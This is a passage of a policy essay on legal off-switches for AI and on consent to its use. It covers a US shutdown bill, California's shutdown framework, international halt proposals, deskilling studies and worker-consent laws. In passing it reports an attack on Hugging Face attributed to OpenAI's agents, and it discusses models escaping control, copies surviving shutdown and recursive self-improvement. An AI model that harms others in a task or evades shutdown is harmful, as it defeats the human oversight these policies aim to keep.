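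A government might use the off-switch in this bill to punish a company it dislikes. The triggers are broad, the Secretary decides whether one has occurred, and the first appeal goes back to the Secretary. The report to Congress and review by an appeals court offer more protection than Anthropic had in June, but a company could lose customers for weeks before a court ruled. The expiry dates and stated reasons that Perez proposes would make abuse harder without slowing a justified stop.

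By 5 October, the bill had at least eleven cosponsors, including two Republicans, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk listed no recorded votes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* notes that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who has called on Congress to act on AI and terrorism, is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee. These changes should help a new version of the bill, though the president could veto it.

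### California tries again

On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom returned to the bill's central idea by signing an executive order asking state officials and outside experts to recommend legal changes within two months. The order did not immediately require companies to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, although some headlines said California had mandated one. Newsom said that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

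Newsom's order asked for recommendations on two matters that the federal bill does not cover. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that an independent organisation would continually verify that the switch works. The experts would also consider changing the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include cases like the attack on Hugging Face.

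The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relies on the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. They could act before the harm occurred, whereas the federal Secretary could do so only after some other covered incident. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily.

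"Compelling evidence" could be a demanding standard. In the earlier example of a $50 million stop and a $10 billion disaster, stopping was worth the expense once the chance of disaster exceeded 0.5%. Few judges would call a 1% chance compelling evidence that a disaster was imminent. The standard protects companies from needless shutdowns, but it may also block some that the expected costs would justify. A law could set a lower standard for a one-day suspension and keep the higher one for anything longer.

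Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. If the threat came from a few customers' accounts, the state should suspend those accounts and leave the model running. This works only if the developer has built controls that precise, which Anthropic lacked in June. The federal bill's requirement that companies be able to suspend specific accounts and users would complement California's rule.

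After every shutdown, California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update the state's safety guidance. Developers would also have to show in advance that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by about 22 July, 48 hours after it identified its own agents as responsible.

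According to CalMatters, the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. This would let the developer, which knows its own model better than the state does, act first, and most developers would probably cooperate. But if the state had to ask first, a fast-moving agent could do more damage before the company answered. A statute would need to set a deadline for the company to respond, perhaps of minutes in the most serious cases.

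Independent auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have enough access to the models to do so, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The report suggests that the state assign auditors to companies, because an auditor chosen and paid by a developer has a reason to please it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. This matters for off-switches in particular, because a finding that a shutdown leaves copies running would be unwelcome and expensive for the developer.

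According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

None of this is binding, and California can't yet issue such orders. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's work on issues such as independent evaluation, but did not endorse the shutdown power in the remarks CalMatters reported.

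Voters might also get to decide on an off-switch. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which assesses ballot proposals, has described an initiative to create an AI commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. The measure would allow civil and criminal penalties. The commission could also delay some expansions of AI capabilities, which would give the public limited control over new systems.

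### Britain's missing power

In November 2026, two months after the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten critical gaps in the country's rules. One was the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute is internationally respected for its testing, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. It cannot make a developer act if they disagree about whether a model is safe.

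A British law would have limited reach because, as the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models. Ministers could perhaps order a company to stop serving British customers or to shut down a model in a British data centre, but they could not stop the same model from running in Texas. Such orders would still be useful if British hospitals or banks were in danger from their own AI systems, but stopping an attack from abroad would require another government's help.

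### Stopping development everywhere

Some researchers therefore want governments to build an off-switch together that would stop the development of dangerous new systems across many countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, has published some of the most detailed proposals. Its researchers want governments to create the necessary laws, institutions and technical controls first, so that they can impose a halt when they decide one is needed. Governments that disagree about whether to halt now might still agree to prepare.

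MIRI has also outlined a possible halt under an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using safe, existing AI systems. The halt would last until researchers had developed adequate protections, which might take decades.

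This plan would require governments to find the world's large stocks of chips and keep monitoring them, whereas a national off-switch can end a known process within minutes. The plan might work while frontier training needs huge data centres, but as methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to reach the same capability, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller facilities. MIRI's researchers accept that such progress could weaken the agreement and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

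A shorter halt would require less of governments. "Plan A", by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, would pause development for a couple of years and use elaborate measures to stop China and other countries from cheating, according to Semafor. Semafor's columnist compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that his goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. But rival governments would have to agree to the pause, so its chances depend heavily on whether someone can persuade them.

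An international off-switch also raises the problem of who controls it. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes placing most of the computing power used for frontier AI in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, which could halt dangerous work by cutting off access. To prevent the organisation from abusing its position, member states could stop the facilities themselves, by means ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases.

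Dividing control in this way makes it harder for one body to keep a dangerous system running. But it gives more governments a way to stop everyone else's work, by mistake or to gain an advantage. Requiring several states to act together would reduce that risk, though it would also delay a shutdown. The proposal's last resort, intervention by a single state, avoids the delay but could start a serious international conflict.

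## What a right of consent would be, and the arguments over it

Most of the laws and bills above concern stopping an AI system that is already running. A right to refuse a system before it starts running would need just as much drafting, because a rule that "people must agree" leaves open who must agree, to what, what counts as agreement and whether they can change their minds later.

### Filling in the right

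In the case of the city council that wants AI to decide housing claims, several groups could assert a right to refuse, each refusing something different. The table gives one possible version of the right for each group.

| Who agrees | To what | By what act | What withdrawing would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user, such as a claimant | AI deciding her own case | A choice between AI and a human decision | A caseworker who can still decide it |
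| Workers | AI taking over their tasks | Agreement through their representatives | Staff with the skills to take the tasks back |
| A community | AI in a local service | A local vote | An older procedure to return to |
| A nation | AI throughout an institution such as the courts | A statute or referendum | A new law, and institutions able to carry it out |
| Humanity | A model that could endanger everyone | Perhaps a treaty | Control of every copy |

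People who consent to the use of AI have not necessarily consented to its replacing anyone. The council's staff might welcome a program that drafts decisions for them to check, but object if the same program starts deciding alone. New models raise another problem, because a supplier can change the model behind a service without changing anything the user sees. If people have consented only to the use, an update needs no new agreement, even if the new model behaves quite differently. But if their consent covers only a particular model, the council must ask again at every update, and people will soon stop reading the requests. It might be sensible to require new consent only when an update removes a human check or gives the system new powers, though someone would have to judge when that had happened.

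The mere appearance of consent is easy to produce. A claimant who has to tick a box before she can apply for housing has agreed only in a very thin sense, because without ticking it she has no claim at all. Her refusal blocks something only if she can still get a decision after refusing.

Withdrawal of consent is the hardest part to guarantee. The council can promise claimants that they may return to a human caseworker at any time, but it will struggle to keep that promise if it has dismissed the caseworkers. The last column of the table therefore mostly lists people and procedures that need continued funding.

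### The argument from imposed risk

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe often argue for consent along these lines:

1. People may not expose others to a grave risk without their agreement, unless something outweighs the objection.
2. Some AI systems expose people to a grave risk.
3. Most of those people have not agreed, and nothing outweighs the objection.
4. So developers may not build or run those systems until the people at risk agree.

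In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a version of the first premise, that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that if we ignore such a right and only add up expected benefits and harms, there is no moral difference between endangering yourself for some gain and endangering someone else for the same gain. The threshold rule for ordering a stop has this defect, since it lets a developer's lost revenue outweigh a danger to strangers who would get none of that revenue.

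However, nearly everything people do exposes somebody to some risk, so a right against all such risk would forbid even driving to work. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers limiting the right to risks above some threshold, or letting people infringe it if they pay compensation. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies and why.

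Suppose consent were required only above a one-in-a-million chance of death for any individual. An AI system certain to kill ten random people in a country of 300 million would need nobody's consent, because each person's risk would be one in 30 million. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would pose a risk a thousand times the threshold. The argument therefore suits catastrophic risks much better than everyday ones. It also depends on whether we add up the risks from different systems, because a thousand systems each just below the threshold would together expose everyone to a risk of almost one in a thousand.

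Compensation, the main alternative to consent, can work for some harms but not for the gravest risks. Endörfer, who writes on the ethics of risk, points out that banning highly beneficial activities would mean losing a great deal, and thinks that compensating the people they harm is likely to be an important part of any compromise. That could work for a family whose housing claim the council's system wrongly rejects. It can't work for a disaster that kills the people owed the money or bankrupts the company that owes it.

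Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also considers the rights of those who impose risks on others. This explains why driving is acceptable. Drivers could hardly live their lives without endangering one another a little, and each of them benefits from being allowed to. A company that builds superintelligence has no comparable need to run the risk, and the people it endangers may get little in return. The second premise is a factual claim about particular systems, and Thorstad's doubts about forecasts of catastrophe count against it. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to accept the conclusion.

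### The argument from self-government

A different argument doesn't require AI to be dangerous at all:

1. People should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them.
2. Handing part of a shared institution to AI is a collective decision that affects the people who depend on the institution or work in it.
3. They can't influence it if companies and officials decide alone.
4. So they should have a say before it happens.

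Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity. According to Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle* (2017), the intuition behind it is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they have little or no control over.

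The second premise holds for only some uses of AI. A new supermarket can ruin the shop next door, but few people think the shopkeeper should have a vote on whether it opens. Much the same is true of an AI product that customers can ignore. Courts, schools and housing offices are different, because the people who depend on them usually can't go elsewhere.

Even where the premises hold, the argument supports only consent by a group, through a vote that can fail, and not a veto for any single member.

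It is also hard to say who belongs to the group, because who is affected by a decision depends partly on what is decided. If the council adopts the system and other cities copy it, the decision also affects claimants in those cities, whom nobody could have listed beforehand. In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) accepts the radical conclusion that, in an ideal world, there need be no limit on who gets a vote. He had earlier compared the principle with its rivals in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*.

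The main rival to the all-affected principle gives a vote only to people who are subject to the law. Californians could then vote on a law about a Californian model, but a translator in Kenya who loses her work to the model could not. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with even the best version of this rule and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. The broader principle seems closer to the truth for AI, because a model's effects cross borders so easily. But no institution exists in which the Kenyan translator could vote.

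People who have more at stake might also deserve more votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss several ways of doing this, including weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects her interests. Suppose the council's plan affects 200 staff, 3,000 claimants and 100,000 other residents. With equal votes, the other residents decide. If each staff member's vote is instead weighted at 50, each claimant's at 20 and each other resident's at 0.1, the three groups have 10,000, 60,000 and 10,000 votes, and the claimants decide. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely decides the result, and the council would want to set them. In another scheme Angell and Huseby discuss, by Goodin and Tanasoca, nobody has to set weights. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they choose, so a claimant could use most of hers on housing.

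Goodin's view about voters is radical, but he also thinks the logic of democracy sets some limits on what they may vote on. One plausible limit is that a majority shouldn't be able to give a power away permanently, because that would take the decision from every later majority. A vote to adopt AI could do this unintentionally if the city later found that it couldn't manage without the system.

### The argument from reversibility

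This possibility leads to the third argument, which connects consent with the off-switch:

1. An off-switch protects people only if somebody is willing to use it.
2. Once AI has taken over a role, people let the alternatives lapse, so stopping it becomes more expensive.
3. The more expensive a stop is, the stronger the evidence of danger has to be before anyone will order one.
4. In the end, hardly any evidence they are likely to get will be strong enough.
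5. So people have to decide before AI takes over the role.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to the power grid, which nobody could shut off without immense damage, and expects that using the off-switch will become "more and more prohibitive". Control passes to the machines without anyone seizing power, through a series of small decisions that each look sensible because they save time or money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, and still find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

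If dependence raised the cost of the $50 million stop in the earlier example to $2 billion, with the same $10 billion disaster at stake, the threshold for stopping would rise from 0.5% to 20%. For an alarm with a 5% chance of being real, letting the system run has an expected cost of $500 million. Before the company came to depend on the system, it would have stopped it for $50 million. Afterwards it should let the system run, because stopping would cost four times as much as the expected harm. For each such alarm, dependence raises the expected cost of the company's best option by $450 million.

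The managers in this example are right to leave the system running, given what a stop would now cost, and better training for emergencies wouldn't change that. If the company made a mistake, it was earlier, in letting the cost of stopping rise fortyfold.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) recounts the general problem, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched for them to do much about the bad ones. Collingridge's dilemma supports premise 2, but it also raises a problem for the conclusion, because it implies that people would be giving or refusing consent when they know least about the technology's effects.

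The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 4, because asking people first doesn't make it easier to stop later. A city that dismisses its caseworkers after voting for AI depends on it as much as a city that dismissed them without a vote. A working alternative makes stopping easier, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over.

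If such a fallback cut the cost of a stop from $2 billion to $200 million, the threshold would fall to 2%. The company would then stop at the 5% alarm and be $300 million better off on average. If an alarm like that came once in ten years, the fallback would be worth up to $30 million a year. A company that expected other people to bear most of the harm would pay much less for it, and might reasonably, from its own point of view, not keep it at all. Consent could help here, because people with a right to refuse can agree on condition that the fallback exists and that somebody tests it every year. I doubt that the argument supports any simpler kind of consent, because agreeing without conditions would leave people no better protected than before.

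### Do people lose the skills they would need?

Premise 2 is partly a claim about human skills, which researchers can test. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

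Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, a hospital that switched its AI off would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before it bought the system.

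There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of the fall. Doctors did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Most of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that centres with unusually high rates at the start may have drifted back towards the average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

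Even when they used AI, doctors in the study's second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients, was lowering the rate for everyone. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

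A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
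|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The loss of skill may therefore be real but fade once AI is gone. If so, using an off-switch would be most dangerous in the first days or weeks. But the Norwegian result is also limited, because AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

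Studies of other work are just as mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading. Once they lost access to AI, people who had used it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. According to *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), this happened after about ten minutes of use, so it may have more to do with motivation than with skill. The review also describes a field experiment with almost 1,000 high-school pupils. Those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better marks in practice, but 17% worse marks than other pupils in an exam without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant kept part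 of their productivity gains when the system went down.

Beginners may matter more to the argument than experts. In another of the review's examples, 133 patent lawyers used AI for three months. It improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors', but the juniors showed no average gain on a later task without AI. Riva and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it. An organisation might rely on senior staff who can still do the work without AI, then discover when they retire that nobody else can. Few studies could detect this, since most last for minutes or weeks.

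*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model which predicts that a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it, because the speed of learning depends on how much skill remains. For example, if a workforce's skill can grow by 10% a year, it recovers in about seven years from half its original level, but takes about 48 years from 1%. Real people can also learn from books, recordings and foreign experts, so I would not put much weight on the centuries. The proposal that follows from the model is still sensible: regular "fire drills" in which people do the work without AI. An organisation could also learn from these drills how much a stop would disrupt its work, which it otherwise has to guess.

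### Objections

Nobody asked the public before the car, the internet or the smartphone arrived, and most people are glad to have them, so it is fair to ask why AI should be different. One answer is that medical researchers have long needed, in most cases, people's consent before testing a new drug on them. Van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is also an experiment on people, because some of its effects will appear only once society is using it. He counts Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in computer, as an experiment, but not a bridge of a familiar design. On this view, the demand for consent would cover only uses of AI that people have little experience with.

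I think the objection is still partly right. If people had voted on the car in 1900, they could hardly have considered suburbs or climate change, because they didn't foresee them. Van de Poel himself rejects informed consent as the test for new technology, partly for this reason. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had proposed that test, provided people receive the information a rational person would need. Van de Poel replies that this information sometimes doesn't exist for an experimental technology.

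But ignorance can't rule out consent altogether. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that almost all decisions involve probabilities that nobody fully knows, so if consent required known risks, people could consent to very little. They can still agree to a limited trial. The council might ask residents to approve AI decisions on 500 claims over three months, with a caseworker checking each one and the trial ending unless residents renew it. Van de Poel's own framework is similar. Its 16 conditions include monitoring the experiment, expanding it gradually, being able to stop it and keeping the technology from becoming locked in. This reply fails for the largest risks, because there is no way to try a model on 500 people first if it might escape everyone's control.

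The holdout objection is that if everyone must agree, one person can block a plan however much it would benefit the rest. In a large enough group, someone almost certainly will. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that 1,000 people all agree is about 37%, and for 10,000 people it is less than one in 20,000. Where people's risks can be separated, each person can decide for herself, as a claimant can when the council offers a human decision. But a nuclear meltdown threatens the whole neighbourhood, and no neighbour can opt out of that risk alone. For such cases, van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body.

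Putting the decision to a vote solves the practical problem but weakens the argument from imposed risk. If a claimant has a right not to be put in danger, her neighbours can't waive it by outvoting her. Van de Poel sees that a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, so he adds further conditions. The people in the experiment must be able to influence it and withdraw from it, the vulnerable must have extra protection, and the benefits and dangers must be shared fairly. These are good safeguards, but people can't withdraw from the collective risks that made a vote necessary. They are left with a right to a fair decision about the risk, which is worth having but is not a right to refuse it. Supporters of consent should probably admit this when they talk about humanity as a whole.

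Refusal can also hurt people. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found larger polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before it. If AI accounts for the whole difference, a refusal would leave about 76 in every 1,000 patients with an undetected polyp. Under the argument from self-government, those patients should have a vote too, because the decision affects them. A hospital's staff couldn't claim to speak for them. The argument from imposed risk fits this case less well, since it covers the danger of acting but mostly leaves out the danger of not acting.

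Narrower refusals could reduce the harm. People could refuse new models and still keep the old ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that restraint should ideally let people keep using existing systems, because this reduces both what people give up and the political resistance. A refusal could also expire after a year or two, so that people would have to look at the evidence again. Patients who needed a refused model before then would still go without it.

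Finally, some of the people whom AI will affect most haven't been born, so nobody can ask them. The same is true of every constitution and motorway, and it would be absurd to do nothing until they could answer. Present voters can appoint someone to speak for future people, but that person would be guessing what they want. It is easier to say what would let them decide for themselves: a working alternative to AI and enough people who still know how to use it. If the council keeps caseworkers who can decide a claim by hand, the residents of 2060 can reverse a choice they had no part in making.

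## Consent before AI replaces people at work

An employer who wants to replace a worker with software rarely needs the worker's consent. Depending on where the worker is employed, the law may entitle them to a warning, a human review, a hearing, or representatives who can delay part of the plan. A few unions have won the power to refuse through their contracts, usually after a strike.

Suppose an insurer employs 600 people at one site and wants to replace 80 of its claims handlers with an AI system. Each earns $60,000 a year, so the insurer would save $4.8 million in annual salaries, before paying for the system. The table starts with the weakest rules and assumes each one applies to this insurer.

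| Rule | What the 80 handlers could do | Could they stop the replacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the state (New York's bill) | Read about job losses in an annual summary | No |
| Notice to workers (California's SB 951) | Learn 60 days ahead that AI is the reason | No |
| Human review (California's SB 947) | Get a person to check the result if software chose who goes | No |
| Consultation (a proposal in the magazine *Commonplace*) | Question the plan through elected representatives and get a written answer | No, but they could delay it |
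| Co-determination (Germany) | Hold up software that can monitor staff, and force the insurer to pay compensation | Not the job cuts themselves |
| Veto by contract (the US dockworkers' terms) | Refuse fully automated claims handling | Yes, until the contract expires |

### Notice

California already required employers to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff of at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more staff. But they did not have to say whether AI was the reason, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will require them to disclose this from January 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must list the jobs lost to automation, the tasks to be automated and the type of system under the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement".

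The handlers would learn why they were being dismissed but would get no more time than before. A union could use the details in bargaining, and a handler without a union might at least learn which skills to avoid when retraining. The insurer could avoid giving the notice by dismissing 40 people in January and 40 in March, since neither group reaches 50, or by not replacing handlers who leave.

Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) summarises, would have closed both gaps. One required 90 days' notice whenever automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Employers would also have had to report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. At companies with more than 100 workers, displaced staff would have had a "right of first bid" on other positions. This was probably the most valuable provision for the handlers that legislators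 cut, because it might have kept some of them employed. The final law's only requirement on hiring is a state report by January 2028.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require employers to report to the state rather than to their workers. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related* (2026) explains that the Act would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and every publicly traded company. Each March, they would estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. If an insurer dismissed its claims handlers in April, the state might not learn of it until the following March.

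The bill passed the state Senate 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it. She had done neither by 4 September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that legislators were urging her to act. A company that missed the deadline could owe up to $500 a day, but Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* notes that the state could waive the penalty if the company filed within 90 days of a warning.

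The bill's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, originally wanted to tax companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped the tax because nobody had a good enough answer about where the money would go. The bill now only collects information, which critics doubt will be reliable. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of directly replacing them, so it is often unclear when AI has caused a job loss. If the insurer's system doubled the speed of its other handlers and the company then cut 80 posts during a bad year, two honest managers might report different numbers of jobs lost to AI.

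Estimates of AI's role in layoffs depend on who is asked and what is counted. The tracker SkillSyncer recorded 267 rounds of layoffs up to July 2026 and found that 56% of the announcements explicitly cited AI or automation as a contributing cause. Gallup found that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for losing their jobs. These findings are compatible because SkillSyncer counted announcements that cited AI as any part of the cause, while Gallup counted people who considered it the main one. But employers can also adjust their explanations to suit their audience, such as investors who favor AI or staff who oppose it. New York's reports would share this weakness, but they could still reveal large changes that a count of layoffs would miss, such as an industry that stops filling its junior posts.

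### Human review

SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars California employers from relying solely on an automated system when deciding to punish or dismiss someone, starting in July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate or can't corroborate. The employer must give the employee written notice with the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of her own data.

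If the insurer's managers decide to abolish all 80 posts, the Act probably gives the handlers nothing, because software hasn't selected anyone. The Act would matter if the insurer had 200 handlers and used performance scores to choose which 80 to dismiss. A handler who scored badly because she took the hardest claims might keep her job after a review, but the insurer could then dismiss a colleague instead and still cut 80 jobs.

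The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it, so the review is weak even as a check on errors. If the insurer's records wrongly show that a handler closed only ten claims in a month, a reviewer who looks at those records will find the same wrong number.

The Act is narrower than SB 7, the version Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and would have protected independent contractors, according to the National Law Review. It would also have required notice before an employer used such a system. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). The sponsors therefore moved the notice to after the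 decision. They also proposed a ban on systems that try to predict employees' behaviour, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* (2026). The final text narrows this to a ban on predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each of the 80 dismissals counted as one violation, the insurer would owe $40,000, less than one handler's salary. Courts can add other remedies, including punitive damages, but the National Law Review (2026) says employees can't sue for lost wages and must mostly rely on the state to enforce the Act. A federal bill with little support would let workers claim up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 for wilful or repeated ones.

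### Consultation

*Breaking AI's Black Box*, published in *Commonplace*, the magazine of the conservative think tank American Compass, proposes rules for companies with 500 or more employees, which would include the insurer. Before using an AI system in any way that affects wages, hours or working conditions, the company would have to disclose the system's purpose and expected effects. It would then discuss the plan in good faith, respond to workers' concerns in a written decision, and reopen the discussion as the effects became clearer. The system could not go live until this consultation had taken place.

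A union would speak for the workers where one exists. Elsewhere, staff would elect at least five representatives without the employer's involvement, who would get time off and access to the relevant information. The workers' representatives at the insurer could ask how often the system wrongly rejects a claim, or propose moving handlers to fraud investigation. They might change the insurer's mind, but if they didn't, it could still dismiss the 80 workers after writing down why it disagreed.

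Representatives who have spent their careers on insurance claims for water damage and car accidents may struggle to question a supplier's figures, and without expert help they can end up hearing only the supplier's case during a consultation. The Roosevelt Institute's *Democratically Deploying AI Means Letting Labor Lead* proposes "AI impact monitors", experienced technologists who would help worker committees audit new systems.

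The proposal urges large employers to start at once, but American labour law complicates this. The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from dominating or financially supporting a labour organisation, a rule meant to stop companies from setting up unions they control. A staff committee that negotiates over working conditions can count as a labour organisation, so an insurer that created and funded such a committee on its own initiative might break the law. Electing the committee without employer involvement would help, but Congress would probably need to specify how much support the company may give.

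### Co-determination in Germany

In Germany, staff can elect a works council at any site with at least five permanent employees. The council is separate from the unions and has rights under the Works Constitution Act, which Parliament amended in 2021 to mention AI. Its power over the insurer's plan varies with the part of the plan in question:

- **The decision to use AI.** The insurer must inform the council in good time and consult it (section 90). The council can bring in an outside expert to assess the AI, at the insurer's expense (sections 80 and 40), but can't block the decision on this ground.
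- **Software that can monitor staff.** The council can block it until the two sides agree (section 87).
- **Rules for choosing whom to dismiss.** The insurer needs the council's agreement to any such guidelines, including guidelines drawn up with AI (section 95).
- **The job cuts.** The council can negotiate over whether and how they happen, but can only compel compensation (sections 111 and 112).

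The council's right over monitoring is broader than the wording of Section 87, which refers to technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies the section to any device capable of such monitoring, which includes most claims software because it records who did what and when. If the insurer switched on such a system without agreement, the council could ask a court to stop it.

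The council's veto is not final, because a conciliation board decides when the two sides can't agree. The board has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and it might approve the system on condition that managers never see figures for individual employees. The right also depends on there being someone to monitor. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a council's attempt to stop the use of ChatGPT, because staff were using it through private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. By the same logic, the council's strongest right, under section 87, may not apply when AI replaces people completely, as with a system that settles claims without any staff involvement.

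The Act provides for two separate negotiations over the job cuts. The first, the reconciliation of interests, covers whether, when and how the cuts happen. The conciliation board can suggest a solution but can't impose it. The second produces a social plan to compensate the people who lose out, and the board can impose the terms of that plan. Cutting 80 of 600 jobs is well above the threshold for both.

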